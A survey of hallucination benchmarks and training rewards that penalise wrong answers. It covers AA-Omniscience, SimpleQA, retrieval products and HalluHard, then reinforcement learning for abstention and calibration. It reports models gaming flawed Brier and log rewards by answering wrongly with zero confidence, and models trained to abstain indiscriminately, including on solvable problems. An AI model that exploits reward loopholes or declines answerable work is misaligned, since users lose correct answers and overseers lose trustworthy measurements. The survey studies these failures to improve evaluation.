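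If a model isn't told the scoring rule, no single way of behaving is best. The model that guessed at 60 questions scores higher when errors carry no penalty, and the one that abstained scores higher when each error loses a point. If each question states its penalty, one model can do well under every rule by guessing when there is no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It can be tested by comparing a model's correct answers and errors at different penalties, without having the model state its confidence as a percentage.

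They tried open rubrics on SimpleQA in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The table shows scores out of 100 without and with this check.

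| Model | Accuracy, rules unstated | L = 1, rules unstated | L = 0, rules stated | L = 1, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the rules were unstated, the check lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini lost 10 correct answers per 100 questions but also made about 19 fewer errors. Across the four models, about a fifth to a third of the answers the check removed were correct. A developer scored on accuracy alone would still lose points by withholding these answers, even though most were wrong.

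With an open rubric, the check improved every score, including accuracy. The accuracy gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers changed the check so that, when errors carried no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. A developer could do the same without an open rubric.

The penalty alone was enough to make the original check worthwhile, since the check raised all four scores at L = 1 even when the models weren't told about the penalty. Without any check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 5 to 18 and Grok's from 2 to 22, so these models could hold back from guessing to some extent when told about the penalty.

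The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. Without the check, all four scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than replying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the models had been instructed to answer only when they were more than 75% confident.

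### When an error costs nine points

In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (October 2026), Yang and Wang tried the heaviest of these penalties on newer models. Their problems concerned steel beams under load and spinning turbine disks, and half of them had a solution. In the other half, the stated load or speed was above the limit at which the beam collapses or the disk bursts, so at least one of the requested quantities didn't exist. The models could reply "cannot solve", but the ordinary prompt didn't warn them that some problems were impossible.

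In one case the load was 30% above the collapse load. Claude Opus 5 noted in its reply that the load exceeded the limit. Although this was good evidence against its answer, the model still gave a value for the bending moment that would remain after unloading and marked the problem "solved".

Yang and Wang then gave eight models a prompt with a scoring rule: 1 point for a correct answer, minus 9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve". The prompt also told them to answer only if they were more than 90% confident. Each model received 38 impossible problems and 38 solvable ones. The table adds up the beam and disk results, with those for the ordinary prompt before those for the penalty prompt. All scores use the same rule, although the models hadn't seen it under the ordinary prompt.

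| Model | Impossible problems declined | Solvable problems declined | Score (maximum 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 → 37 | 0 → 0 | 38 → 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 → 36 | 0 → 23 | −95 → 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35 → 35 | 0 → 0 | −39 → 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32 → 34 | 0 → 0 | −16 → 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 → 32 | 0 → 10 | −79 → −9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 → 25 | 0 → 0 | −214 → −79 |
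| GPT-6-Luna | 29 → 31 | 18 → 31 | −201 → −86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 → 24 | 0 → 0 | −279 → −88 |

Seven of the eight scores rose, but four were still below 0, which a model could score by declining every problem. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 improved without declining any solvable problems, while Haiku improved largely by declining more problems of every kind.

The models' stated reasons help separate detecting a flaw from general caution. Opus 5 declined 25 impossible problems under the penalty and named the physical violation in at least 23 of them. GPT-6-Luna declined 31 impossible problems but named a violation in only three, and in 27 it cited only uncertainty or risk. It also declined 31 of the 38 solvable problems, so its caution didn't distinguish solvable problems from impossible ones. Most of its correct refusals were lucky, much like correct guesses. The scoring rule gives 0 for every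 refusal, whether or not the model has found the flaw.

The effect of the penalty itself is uncertain, because the prompt also drew attention to the option of declining. Yang and Wang used only one penalty, so they couldn't test whether the models adjusted to its size. After correction for 40 comparisons, only two changes were statistically significant. Opus 4.8 declined all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and Haiku declined 16 of the 20 solvable beams, up from none.

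A more direct question worked better than a penalty for some models. On a new set of 40 impossible designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it said no to all 40 and made no mistakes on the solvable designs. Its failures in full answers therefore don't show that it couldn't recognise impossible designs.

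### Objections to error penalties

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and that overestimating the limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't assign numbers to these outcomes.

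How much the size of the penalty matters depends on the models. GPT-5-mini beats o4-mini on SimpleQA at any penalty above about 0.08, so almost any penalty would give the same ranking. For Gemini 3 Pro, when the scoring rules are unstated, the consistency check improves the score only if the penalty is above about 0.5. A benchmark that deducts a quarter of a point would therefore discourage the check, and one that deducts a full point would encourage it.

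Publishing the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions lets readers apply their own penalty for errors. But those numbers describe how a model behaved under one set of instructions, and it might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated a heavy penalty for errors. Testing at several stated penalties addresses this but requires more runs.

A second objection is that open rubrics partly measure how well a model follows a rubric. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. Grok scored 22 at L = 1 when the prompt spelled out the rule, but its score of 2 without the rule is closer to what an ordinary user would get. A model could do well on every open rubric and still invent birthdays in everyday conversation. Benchmarks therefore need some questions with unstated rules, even though any penalty on those questions will be open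 to dispute.

Many real answers also don't fit well into the three categories of correct, wrong and abstained. A model that doesn't know Kalai's exact birthday could truthfully say that it is in the autumn, which is more useful than abstaining and less likely to be wrong than a specific date. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that three categories are still better than two.

Heavy penalties can also favor a model that abstains often over one that solves more problems. With a nine-point penalty for each error, Haiku scored 12 by solving only 12 problems and giving no wrong answers. Fable solved all 38 solvable problems but accepted four impossible ones, so it lost 36 points and finished with 2. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, Haiku's caution was worth more. For most other purposes, Fable is much more useful. The ranking is also fragile,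 since Fable would have come out ahead if it had declined two more of the impossible problems. Scoring the same models at L = 0 as well would show which ones abstain too much, because a program that always abstains gets 0 there too, while a knowledgeable model scores far higher.

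## What current benchmarks report

Several benchmarks now count wrong answers separately from abstentions, but they divide the wrong answers by different totals. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was asked 1,000 short factual questions three times, with its reasoning switched off and no reference material. The model got 28.6% right, abstained on 16.0% and got 55.4% wrong. These results can produce four quite different figures.

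| Figure | Calculation | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct ÷ all questions | 29% |
| Wrong answers overall | Wrong ÷ all questions | 55% |
| Error rate when answering | Wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 66% |
| Hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it | Wrong ÷ everything not correct | 78% |

Any of the last three could appear in a headline as the model's "hallucination rate", so the term means little without the denominator.

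### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall without looking anything up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* for the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each answer with a reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

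The main score, originally called the Omniscience Index and now the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It ranges from −100 to 100 and is equivalent to an error penalty of 1. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) justified the penalty by arguing that models should never make up facts, whereas an attempt that might fail can still be useful in tasks such as coding.

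The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The share of all questions that the model gets wrong is therefore:

Wrong answers overall = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

A model with 90% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate gets 6% of all questions wrong, while a model with 30% accuracy and a 20% rate gets 14% wrong. The more accurate model has three times the hallucination rate but gives fewer than half as many wrong answers.

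The hallucination rate is easy to misread as the share of all questions a model gets wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that description, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. The model actually got about 40% of the questions wrong.

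The rate can even rise when a model learns something. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on the other 20. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 15 of the questions it had declined, it gets 75 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on five. Its rate rises to 80%, although it has made no new errors.

Because this unusual denominator excludes correct answers, adding easy questions that a model gets right lowers its overall share of wrong answers but doesn't change its hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is therefore a better measure of what the model does when it lacks an answer, though the overall share is better for estimating how often users will see a false one.

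Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 as the top three models by net score. It also gives Carbon's hallucination rate and Fable's accuracy. The firm reported Opus's hallucination rate in October 2026, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| Model | Net score | Hallucination rate | Right, all questions | Wrong, all questions |
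|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 11% | 59% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 50% | 65% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 69% | 68% | 22% |

Fable answered the most questions correctly, but Carbon had the highest net score because it abstained or gave a partial answer on more than a third of the questions, compared with a tenth for Fable. Fable would lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point.

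Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Since its net score wasn't among the top three, it must have got fewer than half the questions right. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so the model would be wrong on about 24% of all questions if its accuracy were 60%, or 18% if it were 70%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a rate of 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis changed the questions between the two reports, so the higher figure for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

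OpenAI publishes its own, far lower "hallucination rate." *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (Fortune, 2026) found that the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. Both companies' figures show Astra hallucinating less than Sol, but a reader who saw both 2% and 51% could easily think one was a mistake.

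The best models have improved a great deal on this benchmark. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above 0 when it launched in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 13, getting 53% of the questions right and about 41% wrong. Carbon gets only slightly more right, on a harder set of questions, but gets about 5% wrong, so most of the gain in Google's score came from fewer wrong answers.

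Models are unlikely to be doing well just because they have memorised published questions. Artificial Analysis found that net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

### SimpleQA

Each SimpleQA question has one short answer that shouldn't change over time. The benchmark grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These grades are enough to calculate every figure in the GPT-5.4 table, but a leaderboard needs a single number, and the simplest one, the share of correct answers, doesn't distinguish errors from abstentions.

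*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites SimpleQA accuracies of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search to show that the benchmark has become too easy for models that can search the web. Accuracy is enough for that argument, especially as an estimated 3% of the benchmark's own answers are wrong. But it doesn't show how many of the remaining 4.9% of questions GPT-5 answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer. If it abstained on all of them, its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' formula would be 0%, and if it answered them all wrongly, the rate would be 100%.

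Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, and this omission matters much more for models without web search. The older o4-mini, for example, scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite giving far more wrong answers.

Web search also changes what the test measures. A model without search has to recall the answer or recognise that it can't, while a model with search mostly has to find the right page and read it correctly. In tests by Do Rosario and colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 94.8% when it could search a set of documents collected for the questions.

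### Products that answer from documents

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) products, which search a company's documents and pass the relevant passages to a language model. Customers usually want such a product to indicate when the documents don't contain an answer.

Do Rosario and colleagues tested three of these products in August 2026. They used SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, collected one web document for each question, and gave all three products the same documents. They found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer, and kept those questions as "canaries" to see whether a product would answer without support from its documents.

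A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and an abstention earned 0, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. Any answer to a canary question also lost 4 points, even if it was correct. The products received no information about the scoring, so the results reflect how they normally behave. The final score is the average number of points per question.

| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Right when answering | Canary questions answered | Score |
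|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Not applicable | −1.933 |

The three products were about equally accurate when they answered, but they differed greatly in how often they declined. Gemini had the highest accuracy and answered 53 of its 54 canary trials (18 questions, three times each). OpenAI's product ranked above Gemini on the penalty score, although the difference narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance.

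Of Gemini's 53 answers to canary questions, 33 were correct. An ordinary benchmark would have given full credit for these. The model may have learned some of the facts in training, so the correct answers weren't necessarily lucky, even without support from the documents. Still, 62% accuracy is well below the 80% that the scoring rule requires.

The canary rule also affects the ranking more than one would expect from 18 questions. When the researchers raised the penalty to 9, Gemini fell behind CustomGPT.ai, 0.588 to 0.645. If they had credited correct answers to canary questions, Gemini would have stayed ahead, about 0.70 to 0.67.

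CustomGPT.ai employs do Rosario and colleagues, and its product came third on their main score. They had meant to tell all three products to decline when the documents didn't contain an answer, but the instruction never reached CustomGPT.ai's product. It still declined most often, partly because its search often failed. It abstained on 289 questions that the documents answered, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no sources. The scoring rule gives these abstentions the same score as justified ones.

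Outside the canary questions, CustomGPT.ai's search returned sources for 98% of its wrong answers, and Gemini's search did so for all of its wrong answers. The presence of a source is therefore weak evidence that an answer is supported, and someone has to read the source to check.

### HalluHard

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the tested model answers, another model generates two follow-up questions in the user's role, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

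An automatic judge then extracts individual claims from the answers, searches the web and reads the cited sources in full, including PDFs. It checks whether each source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but said the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when its questions are meant to have answers that don't change.

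The main measure is the share of checkable claims that fail. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the three subjects with citations and sampled up to five claims per answer. Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge instead looks for software packages, imports and functions that don't exist. The measure for programming is the share of answers containing at least one of these.

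The table shows the effect of web search. The first column of results averages all four subjects, while the other two cover only the questions about research papers.

| Model | Hallucination rate, without → with search | Source check failed | Support check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 54% → 38% | 28% → 6% | 74% → 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% → 30% | 39% → 7% | 84% → 30% |

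Search nearly eliminated invented sources, but the models still often cited real papers that didn't support their claims. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. The models also couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. Search didn't help in every subject, and Opus's rate on programming questions rose slightly, from 26% to 29%.

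HalluHard counts a true claim as a hallucination if its source doesn't support it, so a 60% rate doesn't mean that 60% of what Opus said was untrue. A model without web search has to recall its sources as well as its facts, so it may state a fact it has learned and then invent a reference for it. Counting this as a hallucination is reasonable because a reader who relies on the reference has been misled. The rule also catches some guesses that happen to be true but lack a supporting source, which SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience can't do.

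Abstentions hardly enter the calculation, since a reply of "I don't know" contains no claims to check. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims stops a model from improving its rate by saying less. Such sampling does prevent long answers from dominating, but a model could still score well by making only safe, uninformative claims.

On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Small differences between models therefore don't mean much.

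In the three-turn design, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. By then, those references were part of the text the model was continuing, so repetition within one conversation is poor evidence that a model learned a falsehood in training. Tests for false beliefs therefore need to use separate conversations.

In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and did worse on the real ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure real name appears in the training text just often enough to prompt a guess. This fits the finding by Ferrando and colleagues that a feature for familiar names can make a model answer when it shouldn't.

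HalluHard's published results date from February 2026, and the newest models they cover are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience have fallen substantially since Gemini 3 Pro, so the HalluHard results are better read as a baseline than as a description of models in late 2026.

Artificial Analysis uses a harsher rule in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey. Models prepare legal documents for 120 tasks, and judges compare them with each task's source files. According to Artificial Analysis, a single material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero.

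### Hedging without being asked

A wrong answer does less harm if its wording warns the reader. *Wrong with Confidence*, a November 2026 study, measured how often wrong answers carry such a warning, without asking the models about their confidence. Five open-weight models answered 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the subject missing. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" leaves out the name Geronimo.

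Raters found no hedge such as "I think" or "might" in 75.3% of the wrong answers to both forms. The share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The "no hedge" category included plain statements and weaker qualifiers such as "likely" and "generally", so an answer in it didn't necessarily sound certain. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely".

The 75.3% figure for wrong answers is also hard to interpret without the figure for correct answers, 88.9% of which carried no hedge. Models hedged more when they were wrong, but not by enough to be much use. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. Ignoring every hedged answer would have reduced the share of wrong answers only from about 44% to 40%. The wording ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where chance is 0.5.

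The study also shows how easily graders can mistake an abstention for an error. When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, which was sensible. The two raters marked many of these replies as incorrect, and their grades agreed closely because both made the same mistake. The researchers found the problem before their final analysis and relabelled 247 replies as abstentions.

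### Which cases each benchmark can separate

The table shows how far each benchmark separates the four combinations of true or false answers and reliable or unreliable processes. It includes Humanity's First Exam because that benchmark repeats its questions.

| Benchmark | True from false answers | Lucky from reliable correct answers | Inventions from a reliable process's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
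| SimpleQA | Yes | No | No |
| AA-Omniscience | Yes | No | No |
| Retrieval test | Yes | Partly: on 18 questions, it identifies correct answers without support in the documents | Partly: on the same 18 questions |
| HalluHard | No: false claims and true claims with bad sources get the same verdict | Partly: a lucky claim fails if its source doesn't support it | No |
| Hedging study | Yes | No: the wording is too weak a signal | No: the wording is too weak a signal |
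| Humanity's First Exam | Yes | Partly: a lucky answer is unlikely to survive 16 attempts | Partly: one error in 16 attempts looks like a slip, but a repeated error could be either |

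## What models learn when trained on these scores

A scoring rule can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times, and a program gives each attempt a score, called a reward. Training then adjusts the network so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely.

Training on accuracy alone encourages guessing, just as accuracy benchmarks do, so researchers have tried rewards that penalise errors or favour accurate statements of confidence. A model trained this way may make fewer errors because it has learned more facts, identifies its reliable answers better, or answers less often. Some rewards also contain loopholes, which matter more in training than in testing because training pushes a model towards whatever behaviour scores highest.

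### A fixed penalty for errors

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a collection of factual questions called CRAG. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-valued reward, which gave −1 for abstentions as well as errors.

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, with five wrong answers, one right answer and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.5, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. With five right answers and one wrong one, the average would be 0.5 and the abstentions would become less likely. Training therefore makes abstention more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1. It also reinforces the single right answer in the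 first case, even if that was a lucky guess.

The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG.

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Abstained, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Abstained, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
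| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Without documents, TruthRL slightly lowered the share of right answers, so the model hadn't gained knowledge. But its abstentions were well chosen. Per 100 questions, the model gave about four fewer right answers and about 41 fewer wrong ones than with the two-valued reward. Earlier steering experiments suggest that models already use something like confidence to decide whether to answer, so the reward may mainly have changed how readily Llama acted on that signal.

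With documents, the share of right answers rose by almost eight percentage points. It rose even more under the two-valued reward, so the gain probably came from practice at using documents, not from the neutral score for abstaining. Qwen lost more right answers as it became more cautious. Without documents, its errors fell from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its right answers fell from 30.6% to 24.9%.

A penalty of 1 suits only one level of caution. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first stated heavier penalties in the prompt, but 11 leading models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the penalty for an error was 100 points. Newer models have responded more to stated penalties in other tests. Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B trained on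 hard competition mathematics.

| Penalty L in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed about five errors and one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed only two or three more errors, along with 19 more right answers. That is still worthwhile for someone who considers an error ten times as bad as a right answer is good.

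Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which guarantees a score of 0. This behavior is hard to train away because when every attempt is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so training can't favor one attempt over another.

The model trained with a penalty of 10 could still answer, but was sometimes too cautious. On one puzzle, it abstained on 72% of its attempts, while the model trained without a penalty was right every time. In one abstention, it followed the same reasoning as the other model but stopped one step before the solution.

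Even with a penalty of 1, the model abstained on many puzzles because its attempt had stalled, not because the puzzles were unsolvable. It solved 77.5% of the puzzles and abstained on 19.5%. When the researchers asked it again after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in all, it solved 92.5% and abstained on 0.5%. It therefore solved about four fifths of the puzzles it had first declined and later answered.

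### One model for different thresholds

Training a new model for every level of caution is expensive, so the alternative is to state the threshold in the prompt, as in an open rubric, and train one model to follow it. Early attempts largely failed. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with varying penalties, its abstention rate changed by only eight percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that their model's abstentions hardly depended on the stated threshold.

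He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the second failure to a standard step in training. After subtracting the average reward for a question's attempts, the usual method divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and half are abstentions:

- With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1. The rewards are −1 and 0, their average is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1 and +1.
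- With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9. The rewards are −9 and 0, their average is −4.5 and their standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are again −1 and +1.

The division removes the effect of the threshold unless the attempts at a question include a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. He and colleagues found that this combination was rare. Their explanation may not apply to the first failure, because Mohamadi and colleagues trained without the division, at least for their puzzles.

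He and colleagues left out the division. This created a new problem, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, and a few questions with very high thresholds can dominate the training. They therefore gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds. By the end of training, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is:

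p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

Answering therefore still pays exactly when p is above t.

Researchers trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%. A single model can therefore adjust its caution on request, although 81% is well short of the 90% requested. When told to answer everything, the model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning, so it hadn't gained knowledge.

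### Paying for honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state its confidence, leaving the user to decide which answers to accept. If the Brier score is the reward, the model does best on a given answer by stating its true chance of being right. But training can also change which answers the model gives.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several such rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. With a stated confidence of q, the plain Brier reward is −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, so a wrong answer given with zero confidence loses nothing. A model that has a 70% chance of being right and states 70% confidence loses 0.21 on average. It would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic reward, ln q for a right answer and ln(1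 − q) for a wrong one, has the same flaw because ln 1 is 0.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on two collections of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, a set of reading questions. Under both plain rewards, its accuracy was at most 0.03% at every difficulty level of every collection. When rewarded only for correctness, it got 95% of the easiest mathematics problems right. Models trained on rewards with this loophole sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, and this collapse would look like a success if judged by calibration alone.

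Adding 1 point for each right answer removes the incentive to fail deliberately. An honest model's expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This is never negative and rises with p, so the model does best by answering as well as it can. If the Brier part counts double, however, the bonus is too small. The expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so deliberate failure again scores better on hard questions.

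The table shows accuracy on the version of HotpotQA from which the researchers removed some passages. Easy questions kept both passages they needed, medium ones kept one and hard ones kept neither.

| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 63% | 42% | 20% |
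| Correctness and double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | 53% | 23% | 10% |

As the formula predicts, the double Brier reward did proportionally more damage on harder questions. It reduced accuracy to nearly zero on one of the mathematics collections but did almost no harm on the other, so a model won't necessarily learn to exploit a loophole.

Wu and colleagues derived the combination of correctness and Brier differently. Suppose a user withholds every answer whose stated confidence is below t, and the model earns 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for a withheld one. Averaging this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly the combined reward in the table, so the training prepares a model for every threshold. It doesn't teach the model to abstain, because even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday has a positive expected reward. The user still has to filter out low-confidence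 answers.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 100 very hard ones. The AUROC here is the probability that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Right | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.72 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 36% | 0.79 |
| After training on the combined reward | 40% | 0.90 |
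| GPT-5, prompted to state its confidence | 68% | 0.71 |

The small model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5 but was much better at identifying which of its own solutions were right. Its four-point gain in accuracy over ordinary training could easily be due to chance, since there were only 100 problems.

Filtering by confidence can leave fewer correct answers when the threshold is high. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separate models with one trained on the combined reward, discarding that model's answers when its confidence fell below each threshold. The two approaches did about equally well at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 10, both got just under 3% of the problems wrong, but the separate model got 63% right and the filtered one only 43%.

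### Better judgement or just more abstention

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of abstentions by asking the model for its best guess after each one. A model that abstains at random would withhold equal shares of its right and wrong answers. The researchers changed the prompt instead of training the model. When they invited GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know", it withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones. Given a longer prompt with a request for its confidence, the points for each outcome and principles of honesty, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its right ones.

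Training can also teach a model to abstain indiscriminately, which may become obvious only on a new subject. Wei and colleagues taught one copy of their model to say "I don't know" to every training question it had failed in all 256 attempts. When they gave it school mathematics problems, it abstained on 91% of them, although the original model had solved 83%. The TruthRL version solved 85% and reduced errors from 16% to 13%. On unfamiliar factual questions from HotpotQA, without documents, TruthRL cut Llama's errors from 54% to 19% and lowered its share of right answers by less than one percentage point.

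In a harder test, Wu and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics and then gave it SimpleQA's factual questions. It got about 6% right both before and after training, but the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.70. Just lowering its confidence in everything wouldn't have raised the AUROC, so some self-assessment carried over. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. Grok 4's error was clearly lower, at 0.31, although the paper's abstract describes Wu's model as on par with it. Wu's model was still badly overconfident. It gave wrong answers with 50% confidence or more to at least 40% of the questions.

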